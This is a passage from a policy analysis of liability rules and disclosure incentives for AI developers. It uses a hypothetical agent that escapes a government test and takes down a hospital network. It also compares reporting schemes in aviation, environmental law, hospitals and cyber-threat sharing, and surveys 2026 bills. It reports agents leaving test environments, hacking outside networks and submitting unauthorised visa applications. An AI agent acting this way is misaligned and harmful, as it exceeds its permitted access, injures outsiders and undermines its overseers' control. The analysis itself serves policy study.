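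In this one test, disclosure may not be worth its cost to society, because the delay costs $5 million and prevents only $4 million of expected harm. The $10 million goes to people the developer has already injured, so it is not a cost to society. But the institute could also use the warning to make its tests of other companies' models safer, and this developer gains nothing from preventing accidents there. Part of the $5 million may also be business that moves to competitors, which is a loss to the developer but not to society as a whole.

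### Who loses what

The table applies the same figures to several possible protections and again assumes that the authorities detect half of all concealment.

| Protection | Cost of disclosure | Cost of silence | Disclosure wins if the penalty for concealment exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $15 million | $2 million | $26 million |
| Confidential report | $5 million to $15 million | $2 million | $6 million to $26 million |
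| Bar on using the report as evidence | $5 million | $2 million | $6 million |
| Liability for past incidents halved after disclosure | $10 million | $2 million | $16 million |
| $100 million cap, lost if someone proves concealment | $15 million | $1.25 million | $27.5 million |
| Unconditional immunity for test harm | $15 million | Nothing | $30 million |
| Immunity for past incidents and test harm, only after disclosure | $5 million | $2 million | $6 million |

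Confidentiality means the institute promises not to publish the report or pass it on. How much this saves the developer depends on whether the earlier victims find out anyway and whether a court can order the institute to hand over the report. If the report stays confidential, those victims could lose up to $10 million in claims that no one has considered. Other testing bodies could also miss a useful warning, though the institute could reduce that loss by describing the danger to them without naming the developer.

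If the law bars the report as evidence, the earlier victims keep their claims but must prove them without it. It is hard to decide how far the bar should extend. If it covers only the document, a lawyer who learns of the report can ask for the server logs it mentions, and the developer again faces much of the $10 million liability. If it also covers everything the report leads to, a developer could make the evidence of its worst incident unusable by mentioning that incident in a report.

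Arlen and Kraakman doubt that firms would trust a rule that lets the authorities receive a report but not use it against the firm. The authorities would have to pretend not to know about an offence. A complete privilege, which keeps the information out of every proceeding, also protects the employees who did wrong. The developer might therefore disclose less under either rule than the table implies.

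Reduced penalties are the easiest protection to justify if the reduction applies only to fines, because the victims lose nothing and the government gives up money it might never have collected. But the American testing centre cannot fine developers, so a legislature would have to create a penalty before it could reduce one. If it halved compensation instead, as in the table, the earlier victims would lose $5 million.

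In this example, a cap that a developer loses through concealment makes silence slightly less expensive than having no cap at all. To collect more than the cap, the hospital group would have to trace the attack and prove that the developer had known of the danger. If it could prove knowledge half the time, it would collect an average of $250 million from each attack it traced, instead of $400 million. The cap doesn't benefit an honest developer here, because disclosure has already removed the danger. It would matter more if some risk remained after disclosure, but then a victim of an honest developer would not be compensated for losses above $100 million unless a fund covered them.

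If the developer has immunity, the hospital group loses its whole claim against it. When the developer receives immunity only after disclosure, the costs in the table are the same as for a bar on evidence, but the victims give up far more, because the earlier victims lose their claims even if they have good evidence of their own.

Immunity also affects precautions that its conditions don't require. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a state policy draft, Weil and Arnold (2025) warn that safe harbours in return for light duties such as transparency would greatly reduce AI companies' incentive to do anything the law does not expressly require. Once a developer has disclosed one tendency and received full immunity, liability gives it no reason to look for others.

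In their view, transparency should make liability work better, not replace it. This is a persuasive argument against immunity, but keeping full liability makes voluntary disclosure harder to obtain, because the more useful a report is to people with claims against the developer, the more liability the developer risks by writing it. A legislature that keeps full liability will probably have to make disclosure compulsory or protect the report itself.

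The government could also pay the developer for the delay. Once the bar on evidence is in place, a payment of just over $3 million would make disclosing cheaper than staying silent, even without a penalty. But developers might exaggerate minor dangers to get the money, so the institute would need to check that a reported tendency was real before paying.

### Proving what a developer knew

A penalty for concealment requires proof that the developer knew about the danger. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can sometimes find out what a company knew, because it can compel testimony under oath and demand documents, but that a private auditor cannot certify that a company does not know something. A testing body that relies on voluntary cooperation is closer to the auditor's position. If it detected only one concealment in ten, the penalty in the example would have to exceed $30 million,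 even with the bar on evidence.

It is also unclear what counts as knowledge. A model might contact an outside system once in 200 runs, and one engineer might mention it in a message that no manager reads. The developer could honestly say that it had reached no conclusion. A better rule would require information that the institute can check, such as the results of specified evaluations and a list of every time the model left its test environment. The institute would then assess whether the list was complete, without having to establish what the developer believed.

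The penalty can also discourage developers from looking for dangers. The developer in the earlier example thinks there is a one in four chance of a dangerous tendency, but this time only the institute can remove it. With the bar on evidence and an effective penalty, looking costs $200,000 for the study plus a one in four chance of a $5 million delay, for an expected cost of $1.45 million. Not looking has an expected cost of a quarter of $2 million, or $500,000, so the developer would rather not look.

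As with an indemnity, the remedy is to require the study. If the institute always notices when a study is missing, a penalty of just over $950,000 is enough. Checking whether a study exists is much easier than proving what somebody knew. Its quality is harder to check, and a developer that wants to avoid bad news can commission a study that is unlikely to find any. *Organizational Misconduct* makes a similar objection to laws that reduce a firm's liability if it has internal compliance systems. Courts and agencies cannot judge how well the systems work, so firms set up largely cosmetic ones that reduce their liability but not their misconduct.

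### When a report becomes a shield

A developer could also use disclosure to escape liability for a risk it already knows about. It might send the institute 300 pages, with the tendency to attack outside systems listed in an appendix among dozens of unlikely dangers. After the outage, it would say it had disclosed everything. *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from NTIA, a policy agency in the Commerce Department, cites a warning from The Future Society, an AI policy organisation, that companies may commission outside audits to escape liability. The organisation calls this "liability-washing".

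The law could require a report to describe each serious danger separately, say how often it appeared and in what conditions, and recommend precautions. Even a report this detailed should protect the developer only from a charge of concealment. If the developer warns the institute that the model attacks other networks, then runs the test itself with an open connection, the warning is evidence that the developer was careless. If the report also protected the developer from liability for the dangers it described, a developer could escape liability for carelessness by describing the danger accurately.

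Secrecy is also a problem for victims, who may already be unable to trace the harm to an AI system. NTIA raised the possibility of safe harbours for companies that disclose incidents, but few commenters addressed safe harbours, and some of those doubted that AI companies should have them. NTIA also said that any such options needed input from the people affected, not just from the companies that would benefit.

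A legislature could protect the developer's report and still give the hospital group the facts it needs. The protection would cover the developer's written analysis and its warnings to the institute, but not the logs, the test instructions or any record that existed before the report. If an agent entered an outsider's network, the institute would have to tell the outsider and give it the relevant logs, which the voluntary practices of October 2026 allow but do not require. The hospital group could then bring its claim without reading the report. Developers would have less protection than in the example, because earlier victims could use the same records, so the penalty for concealment would have to rise to compensate.

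## What does experience with protected reporting show?

The United States has protected reports of mistakes and violations in other fields for up to fifty years, so there is some evidence on whether people and firms respond to protection as theory predicts. Four schemes cover pilots, polluters, hospitals and companies that share warnings about cyber attacks. Most of the evidence is about the number of reports, which is a poor measure of safety because reports can increase without accidents falling. Even when accidents do fall, the cause may be something other than reporting.

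### Pilots, NASA and the ten-day rule

On 1 December 1974 an airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had almost made the same mistake on the same approach. Their airline had warned its own pilots, but it had no regular way of warning other airlines' pilots. The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA handed the programme to NASA, which had no power over pilots.

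Under the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System, a pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong, and NASA removes names and other identifying details before passing it on. An FAA regulation bars the agency from using the report to punish anyone. If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, it can still record that the person broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence as long as four conditions hold:

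- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years;
- the person sent NASA the report within ten days.

NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early days and more than 8,000 a month shortly before the Covid-19 pandemic. The total has passed two million.

People file protected reports partly because they fear detection. Michal Tamuz's *The Impact of Computer Surveillance on Air Safety Reporting* (1987) examines what happened after the FAA introduced computers that automatically detected aircraft flying too close together. Reports to NASA rose because people who now expected the FAA to catch them wanted the waiver. An increase in reports can therefore result from better surveillance rather than from more danger or more candour, and NASA warns against using its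 figures to estimate how often incidents happen.

Nobody can say how many accidents the reporting system prevented. Flying became much safer over the same decades, but airlines also installed collision-warning equipment and improved their training. The system covers the whole country, so there is no comparison group. Its value is easier to see in single cases, such as when several pilots report misreading the same chart and someone corrects it.

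The waiver differs from a general immunity because a pilot who doesn't report gets no benefit from it. A similar deadline for AI developers would be simple to set. The accident exception would limit their protection, since it would cover a developer who reported an agent's attempt to leave its test environment, but not once the agent had disabled a hospital.

### What polluters disclose

Since 1995, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced fines for companies that report their own violations. Its fines have two parts. One recovers what the company saved by breaking the rules, and the other, called the gravity-based penalty, punishes the violation. A company pays no gravity-based penalty if it finds the violation through an audit or a compliance system, reports it within 21 days, normally corrects it within 60 days, and meets several other conditions. If it found the violation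 by chance but meets the other conditions, the gravity-based penalty falls by 75 per cent. The EPA also normally does not recommend the company for prosecution.

Suppose a factory saved $200,000 by neglecting a filter, and the gravity-based penalty would be $1 million. The factory pays $200,000 if it makes a fully qualifying report, $450,000 if it reports a violation it discovered by chance, and $1.2 million if it stays silent and inspectors catch it.

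The policy excludes repeat violations, violations that the law already required the company to monitor for, and those that regulators were about to discover. It also excludes any violation that caused serious harm or may have created an imminent and substantial danger. Neighbours who have suffered damage can still sue.

By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed violations at more than 2,700 facilities to the EPA. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), by Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico, compared these disclosures with what the EPA found through its own enforcement. The typical disclosed violation was relatively minor and more likely to concern paperwork than emissions. A testing body that simply counted reports from AI developers could likewise overestimate how much they revealed about serious problems.

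Two studies by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel are more encouraging. *Coerced Confessions* (2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose a violation if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, and also if they had immunity for what they disclosed. The theory of self-reporting predicts both effects.

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) provides the best evidence from the four schemes that reporting is associated with less harm. Toffel and Short compared facilities that disclosed violations with similar ones that did not. The disclosers' compliance and environmental performance improved afterwards, even though regulators inspected them less. The comparison makes it less likely that the improvement merely followed an industry-wide trend. But it cannot rule out selection effects, because facilities chose whether to disclose, and managers who had already decided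 to clean up may have been the most willing to do so.

AI developers lack the main reason factory owners have to report their own violations. The EPA can inspect a factory without the owner's permission and fine the owner, while the American testing centre needs developers to let it in. Reducing penalties for developers who report themselves, without adding inspections they can't refuse, would leave out half of what Short and Toffel found to work.

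### Medical errors and apologies

Hospitals have two kinds of protection, one for internal analysis and one for what doctors say to patients.

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals send reports of errors to specialist bodies called patient safety organisations. Courts cannot normally order anyone to produce the reports or the analysis that follows, and claimants cannot use them as evidence. A judge can allow the material into a criminal case in narrow circumstances. The protection does not cover medical records, bills or other original documents, so patients can still find out what happened to them.

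No national count includes every report, because hospitals also report to state systems, which have their own rules. Pennsylvania's system is compulsory and confidential, and receives more than 250,000 reports a year. In a 2019 survey by the federal health department's inspector general, 59 per cent of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation. Of these, 80 per cent said the organisation's feedback had helped them prevent harm, but they were judging a service they had chosen.

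Independent checks have found that hospital reporting systems miss most harm to patients. David Classen and colleagues examined the records of 795 patients at three hospitals for a 2011 article in *Health Affairs*. Their review and the other detection methods they compared found a total of 393 injuries from treatment, of which staff had reported four. The inspector general estimated in 2012 that hospital reporting systems captured 14 per cent of the harm to patients covered by Medicare, the American public insurance for older people. Staff often had not realised that they should report the event, and legal protection does not solve that problem.

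Massachusetts passed the first apology law in 1986, and most states now have one. In most of them, a doctor's expression of sympathy, such as "I am sorry this happened to you", is inadmissible in court, but an admission of fault, such as "I cut the wrong artery", is admissible. A smaller group of states protects admissions of fault too.

States adopted these laws at different times, so Benjamin McMichael, Lawrence Van Horn and Kip Viscusi could compare states with and without them in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (2019). They used claims data covering 90 per cent of the country's doctors in one speciality. The laws made no substantial difference for doctors who regularly performed surgery, but those who did not perform it regularly faced more lawsuits and larger average payments under the laws. One explanation is that an apology tells patients about a mistake they would not have noticed, which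 they can then prove with other evidence. A developer that told an outsider about its agent's attack would run the same risk. The study did not show whether doctors apologised more often or whether patients became safer.

Some hospitals go further and investigate the error, explain it to the patient and offer compensation without waiting for a lawsuit. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that lawsuits at the University of Michigan fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient visits after such a programme began, but their study had no comparison group. A later study compared four Massachusetts hospitals that had programmes with similar hospitals that did not. Trends in new claims and defence costs were better at some of the four, and liability did not get worse at any of them. Being open about errors therefore need not cost more than staying silent, at least for an organisation with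 many small claims. A developer facing a single $400 million claim cannot average its costs over hundreds of cases as a hospital can.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act

The 2015 Act bars lawsuits against companies for sharing "cyber threat indicators" with each other or the government, if they follow the Act's procedures. An indicator might be the address of an attacking server or a description of the method of attack. The procedures include removing personal information unrelated to the threat. Companies that warn the federal government are generally protected only if they use the Homeland Security Department's channel.

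*AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, lists several other protections in the Act, including confidentiality and protection from antitrust claims and regulatory enforcement. A company does not forfeit its trade secrets by sharing a warning, and the public cannot obtain the warning through a freedom-of-information request.

These protections cover only sharing information and the monitoring that goes with it. A company that carelessly let attackers in is still liable for doing so, however quickly it warned others. If the developer in the hospital case shared a description of its agent's methods, it could not be sued for sharing it, but it could still be sued for the outage.

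The number of reports may depend little on liability. The volume of indicators shared through the government's automated service fell by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022, according to the department's inspector general, although the legal protection had not changed. One federal agency that had supplied much of the material stopped because of security concerns. The official figures also exclude the large amount that companies share through private industry groups.

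No study with a comparison group has measured whether the Act reduced successful attacks. Congress has let the Act expire twice, and as of 23 November 2026 it was due to expire again on 11 December (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). A temporary funding measure set the December date (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). The two lapses might have allowed a before-and-after test of sharing, if not of safety.

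The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations have asked Congress to keep that provision. The Senate had not begun debating its own defence bill by early November. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, also insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). A protection that may lapse in a few weeks gives a company little reason to set up a permanent reporting team.

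### How late the AI reports came in 2026

AI companies often took weeks or months to disclose that their agents had broken out of tests, and in some cases did so only after independent researchers had found out, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA.

Protecting developers who report incidents can shorten how long they take to warn the victim after discovering an incident, but not how long they take to discover it. In the Hugging Face case, the victim announced the break-in first, and OpenAI traced it to its own models five days later. Better monitoring might have produced an earlier report, but a promise of leniency would not have, because OpenAI did not yet know it had anything to report.

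Public dates rarely separate the time a developer took to notice an incident from the time it then took to report it. Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August 2026, according to a New York Times report that MeriTalk summarised. The case was still recent news in mid-October, up to five months after the first application. Those dates do not show when Anthropic noticed the applications or when it told the State Department. A useful reporting rule would require a developer to record both.

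In 2022, Congress passed a law that will require companies and public bodies in critical sectors that suffer a serious cyber incident to report it within 72 hours, and to report any ransom payment within 24. Infosecurity Magazine's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* cites an estimate that about 316,000 organisations, including hospitals, would have to comply. The requirement takes effect only when CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, issues its final rules. CISA missed target dates for doing so in October 2025 and May 2026.

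Under the 2022 law, CISA can subpoena an organisation that does not report, and claimants cannot use the report itself as evidence. But the duty to report falls on the organisation that suffers the incident. In the hospital case, the hospital group would have three days to report an attack whose source it did not know. The developer might know the source but would have no deadline under this law.

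### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force in early October 2026, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days to report, according to the Turkish article *ABD'de bankalar ve enerji şirketlerine "yapay zeka saldırısını bildir" çağrısı* in Ekonomist. That puts the deadline in mid-February 2027.

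The task force began by warning AI developers in October that they had to report security incidents and deal with them or face unspecified consequences, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Shorouk News. On 17 October, Clayton said that developers were responsible when their products hacked other people's websites. According to MeriTalk, he also said that the task force was considering mandatory reporting. This suggests that no general law required such reports when the task force issued its earlier warning.

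Other parts of the government were preparing to enforce existing law. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force to organise its criminal and civil cases involving AI. It will also write guidance on how prosecutors should judge companies' compliance measures, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Such guidance could reward early reporting, but the department did not promise this in its announcement.

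At its 12 November meeting, the Super Intelligence Force encouraged agencies to limit their enforcement over cyber incidents for the next 12 months, and perhaps longer. Accounts of the meeting differ on who would benefit.

| Account | Where the information came from | Who gets the relief |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, relayed by Shorouk News | An unnamed official | AI companies, so that they report serious incidents |
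| Reuters, carried by CNA | A statement from an administration spokesperson | Operators of critical infrastructure, so that they report weaknesses and attacks |
| Geller | A quoted statement | Companies whose defences AI overwhelmed |

The third account, Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, quotes a statement about organisations that "only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place". That describes a victim of an attack much better than the developer of the attacking agent. In the Reuters account, the administration's statement covers the two groups separately. Emil Michael, the task force's vice chair, is working on standards for developers to report incidents, while the reference to reporting "without fear of legal consequences" concerns infrastructure operators.

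The relief therefore probably covers organisations attacked by AI, but its scope is unsettled. Both readings may be partly right, since AI companies can be victims too, as Hugging Face was.

On the likelier reading, the advice would help the hospital group, not the developer. Regulators might, for example, go easier on the group for failing to protect patients' data. On the other reading, regulators would go easier on the developer. Either way, the hospital group could still sue for $400 million, because the advice is addressed to agencies and does not bind courts.

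If the relief covers developers, its conditions matter more than its length. The FAA waives a penalty only if the person files a report within ten days. If agencies stopped enforcing for a year without requiring reports, developers that reported nothing would benefit as much as those that reported, and enforcement would no longer give any developer a reason to report.

CISA, which runs the channel for sharing information under the 2015 Act, has no seat on the task force. Experts quoted in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) said CISA's absence could make it harder to work with infrastructure operators. Those operators are the people whose reports the task force most clearly wants.

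### What carries over to a few large developers

None of the four schemes would shield a developer from liability for the hospital's outage.

| Scheme | Protection for a report about the $400 million outage |
|---|---|
| Aviation reports | None, because the system excludes accidents |
| EPA audit policy | None, if the outage seriously harmed or endangered people |
| Patient safety reports | Analysis stays out of court; original records and the claim remain |
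| 2015 Act | Nobody can sue over the warning itself; the claim remains |

Developers that ask for immunity in return for disclosure are asking for more than pilots, polluters or hospitals receive. Experience with protected reporting supports protection for near misses and for the report itself, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if disclosure freed a developer from compensating a victim.

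Anonymity is harder to copy, because removing the airline's name from a pilot's report works when thousands of pilots could have written it. There are only a handful of AI developers, and their models behave in recognisable ways, so a competitor might identify the source from the description of the incident alone. A protected channel for individual employees could work better, since many people at a large laboratory might have noticed the same problem. The channel would need a host that neither regulates the developer nor buys from it, as NASA was for the airlines. The American testing centre is not a regulator, but its officials have reported informally to the White House, so a developer may doubt that its secrets would stay within the centre.

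The 2015 Act partly protects commercial secrets, because a developer that shares them keeps its legal rights over them, but a rival that reads the information will still know it. A testing body could pass on the route an agent used to leave its environment without describing how the developer had trained the model.

Severe AI accidents are too rare to study with the statistical methods that 8,000 reports a month allow, but near misses may be common enough. The British institute counted 19 unauthorised actions in four days of testing, and a rule that covered every attempt to leave a test environment could produce a useful record without anyone getting hurt. The medical evidence suggests that investigators should sample the logs themselves, because voluntary reporting caught only four of 393 injuries.

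A full investigation of a rare, serious accident is worth more than another database entry. American aviation has a separate board for these investigations, and claimants cannot use its accident reports as evidence in a damages suit. The proposed ROOT CAUSE Act would create a similar board inside CISA for major cyber and AI incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. The board could not enforce rules, its findings would not make anyone liable, and it would need a majority vote to open an investigation. For an accident in a government-run test, that vote should not depend on officials connected with the testing body.

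## Which liability rules have lawmakers proposed or passed for AI developers?

American lawmakers have proposed some rules that would protect AI developers from lawsuits and others that would make developers easier to sue. Few have become law, and most were written for products on the market. Whether a rule covers an accident in a government test can depend on a single word, such as "release" or "deployment".

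### The Illinois bill on mass harm

The broadest protection is in Illinois Senate Bill 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, which State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026. Under the bill, a developer would be liable for a "critical harm" only if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Victims could not recover by proving ordinary negligence or by relying on strict liability.

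Under the bill, a harm is critical if at least 100 people die or are seriously injured, or if damage to property rights reaches $1 billion. The harm must also come about either through someone making or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations or at a computing cost above $100 million.

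The shield therefore applies only to the worst accidents. A careless developer would owe compensation to every patient if its model seriously injured 99 of them, but would owe nothing if the model seriously injured 100. Even a liability cap would leave the 100 patients some compensation to share.

To qualify, a developer must publish a safety protocol, follow it until it releases the model, and then publish a report summarising its risk assessments. It can redact both documents to protect trade secrets or security, and the bill doesn't require an outside audit. A developer can skip both conditions if it does not reasonably foresee that the model will differ materially from one it has already evaluated.

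A developer cannot yet meet these conditions for a model in pre-release testing, so a court might refuse to apply the shield. But the bill also lets a developer with a similar protocol qualify by signing an agreement that gives a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. The agreement must provide for tests of matters such as cyber and biological risks and let the government release information about its evaluations of publicly released models.

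That alternative does not require the developer to have released the model being tested. A developer could sign an agreement with the American testing centre and then claim the shield for an accident during the test that the agreement allowed. The government needs only permission to publish, so the developer would keep the shield even if the centre published nothing.

The developer would have to certify to the state's Attorney General that it had signed such an agreement. A false or misleading certificate would violate the Act, but the bill sets no penalty for one. The bill also does not expressly withdraw the shield from a developer that hid a dangerous tendency from the testing body. Victims would have to prove that hiding it was reckless.

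The bill has stalled. The Senate extended its deadline several times, and on 22 May 2026 the bill went back to the Senate's Assignments committee (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). Cunningham wrote in April that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the legislature's term ends in January 2027.

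Illinois did enact a different law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, as the Daily Herald reported. It requires large developers to undergo annual outside audits and report on safety. Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement follows a year later, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Victims cannot sue under the act, but it does not shield developers from ordinary negligence claims.

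### The RISE Act and professional users

The federal Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act would protect a developer from claims over its product's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced it in June 2025. She argued that professionals should remain responsible for their advice and need information from developers to choose their tools well (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, 2025). She denied that the bill created "blanket immunity".

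The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025) requires a developer to publish a model card and the model specification before deployment. The model card describes the model's training data, evaluations and limits. The specification contains the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, including those that users cannot see. The developer must also tell professionals how the product is known to fail. It may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and it must justify each redaction in writing.

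A developer loses the protection if it acts recklessly or commits wilful misconduct, and the bill doesn't affect fraud claims. The developer must update its documents within 30 days of deploying a new version or discovering a serious new way the product fails. If it misses that deadline and the omission causes a later injury, the protection doesn't apply.

This update rule is better designed than anything in the Illinois bill because it ties protection to what the developer has learned. But like penalties for concealment, it doesn't affect a developer that never looks for failures, since the 30 days start only when the developer discovers one.

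The Act would not help the developer in the hospital case, because the institute's testers are not professionals serving a client and the hospital group is nobody's client in the test. The bill also has little support. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker page, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025), lists no cosponsors and no action after the bill's introduction.

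### Certification in exchange for protection

Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, proposed a more demanding exchange in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would license private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers against them. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that earned a certificate would be protected from tort claims over other people's misuse of their models.

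Under Ball's scheme, a developer would lose its protection if it was reckless, grossly negligent or deceitful, or if it failed to meet its certifier's standards. The government could revoke the licence of a certifier that overlooked violations, which matters because developers would choose their own certifier and might prefer a lenient one.

The protection is poorly suited to accidents during a test. In the hospital case, no customer misused the model, and the agent left the exercise without anyone telling it to. The developer could argue that the institute misused the model by leaving the network connection open, but that would stretch a protection meant for misuse by customers.

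California considered a similar exchange in Senate Bill 813. Under an earlier version, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise.

The presumption would have changed less than it seems to, because a claimant who sues for negligence already has to prove carelessness. It would have helped developers most against claimants with weak evidence. Outsiders harmed in a secret test would often have weak evidence, because other people hold the logs.

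Legislators dropped the presumption of care from SB 813 before Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026. The final text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) also contains no liability cap or immunity. An audit that follows the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. The closest thing to protection is a clause under which failing to meet a standard does not, by itself, make anyone liable.

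A developer can show a jury a good audit, and a claimant can point out what the audit missed. Courts already treat compliance with safety regulations much the same way. California's rule covers lawsuits over the "development, modification, or use" of AI, so it would apply to harm that occurs before release.

The California law written by State Senator Jerry McNerney will have little effect for some time, because a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the requirements for auditors that want official designation. Developers don't have to hire a designated auditor. Such an auditor may accept payment from the company it audits, but the amount cannot depend on the result. McNerney said in his office's announcement, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, that California was acting because Washington was unable or unwilling to.

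### The European rule for supervised tests

The European Union's AI Act requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, which are controlled environments where a company can test an AI system before release. The company agrees on a plan with a national authority, which supervises the work and can stop it if a serious risk cannot be reduced.

Under Article 57(12) of the AI Act, the authority cannot fine the company for breaking the Act during the experiment if the company keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. If the authorities responsible for other laws, such as data protection law, also supervised the test and gave guidance, they cannot fine the company under those laws either. But the company remains liable under ordinary European and national law for damage the experiment causes to third parties.

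Suppose a developer follows the plan exactly, but its agent breaks a rule that would normally bring a €10 million fine and does €400 million of damage to a hospital. The developer pays no fine, but the hospital can still claim the full €400 million, even though the authority approved the plan. If the developer ignored the guidance, it could also face the fine.

This division is reasonable because the victim gives up nothing and the developer still has a reason to take precautions beyond those in the plan. American lawmakers could not copy it directly because the American testing centre imposes no fines that it could waive.

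The rule also doesn't make the hospital's claim easier to win. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have helped claimants prove fault in AI cases. A different directive makes producers liable, without proof of fault, for defective software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. But it compensates only individuals, so a hospital company could not use it. An injured patient could try to claim under it, though the developer would argue that a model still under test had not reached the market.

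Article 57(12) of the AI Act is law, but it has effect only in countries with an operating sandbox. It does not cover tests run by the US or UK government, and the Act excludes systems used only for national security.

### The Senate's unpublished duty of care

In September 2026, Senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz (the Commerce Committee chair) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) were negotiating a federal duty of care for developers of the most advanced models. Companies would have to design their products with the aim of preventing "catastrophic risks", according to CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The negotiators also hoped to let the government block the release of unsafe models and let companies challenge those decisions in federal court.

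A proposed Senate bill would let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The secretary could also send government auditors to test the developer's products (Reuters, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable. The bill's text was not public by 14 September (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

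The powers Reuters described belong to the government. A duty of care in a federal statute does not automatically let victims sue, because courts usually require Congress to have created that right. The hospital group might still cite a breach of the federal duty as evidence in an ordinary negligence case.

But the hospital group could lose even that case. Part of the draft would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, such as the use of AI to design a nuclear or biological weapon. If this applied only to state regulators, victims would keep their tort claims. If it also applied to state tort law, a victim could be worse off with a federal duty of care than without one. The provision might not affect the hospital group, since Cruz said he was working on biological and nuclear threats, and a network outage is neither.

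Government auditors would also change the basis for participation in testing, which is voluntary under the executive order of June 2026. If participation became compulsory, a court could no longer blame a developer for agreeing to a badly planned test.

The bill's prospects were poor from the start. President Trump said in mid-September that existing powers were adequate, which suggested he would not sign new rules.

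### Drafts that would widen liability

Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, released as a discussion draft on 18 March 2026, would go much further for victims. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026), developers would face claims for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty. The harms covered include financial loss, which would fill the biggest gap in the hospital group's present case.

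If a developer and a deployer (a company that uses the system) both contributed to the harm, either could have to pay for all of it. A deployer that substantially modified the system would count as a developer. An institute that switched off a model's filters might also count as one, but it would keep its immunity unless Congress removed it. Courts would not enforce contract terms that waived rights or unreasonably limited liability.

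The draft would also require developers to take part in federal evaluations, and any that refused could owe at least $1 million a day. In an Energy Department programme with containment protocols, testers would try to make advanced systems misbehave. The law firm's description doesn't mention any protection for developers if one of these tests goes wrong. Blackburn had not formally introduced the draft when the firm wrote about it in late March.

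The AI LEAD Act, a September 2025 bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue in federal court over defective designs and missing warnings. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*, the bill would also apply to harm that occurred before it became law, which raises questions of fairness and due process.

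On 1 October 2026, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, a developer would face criminal and civil liability for failing to put reasonable safeguards in place if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. Operators would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage.

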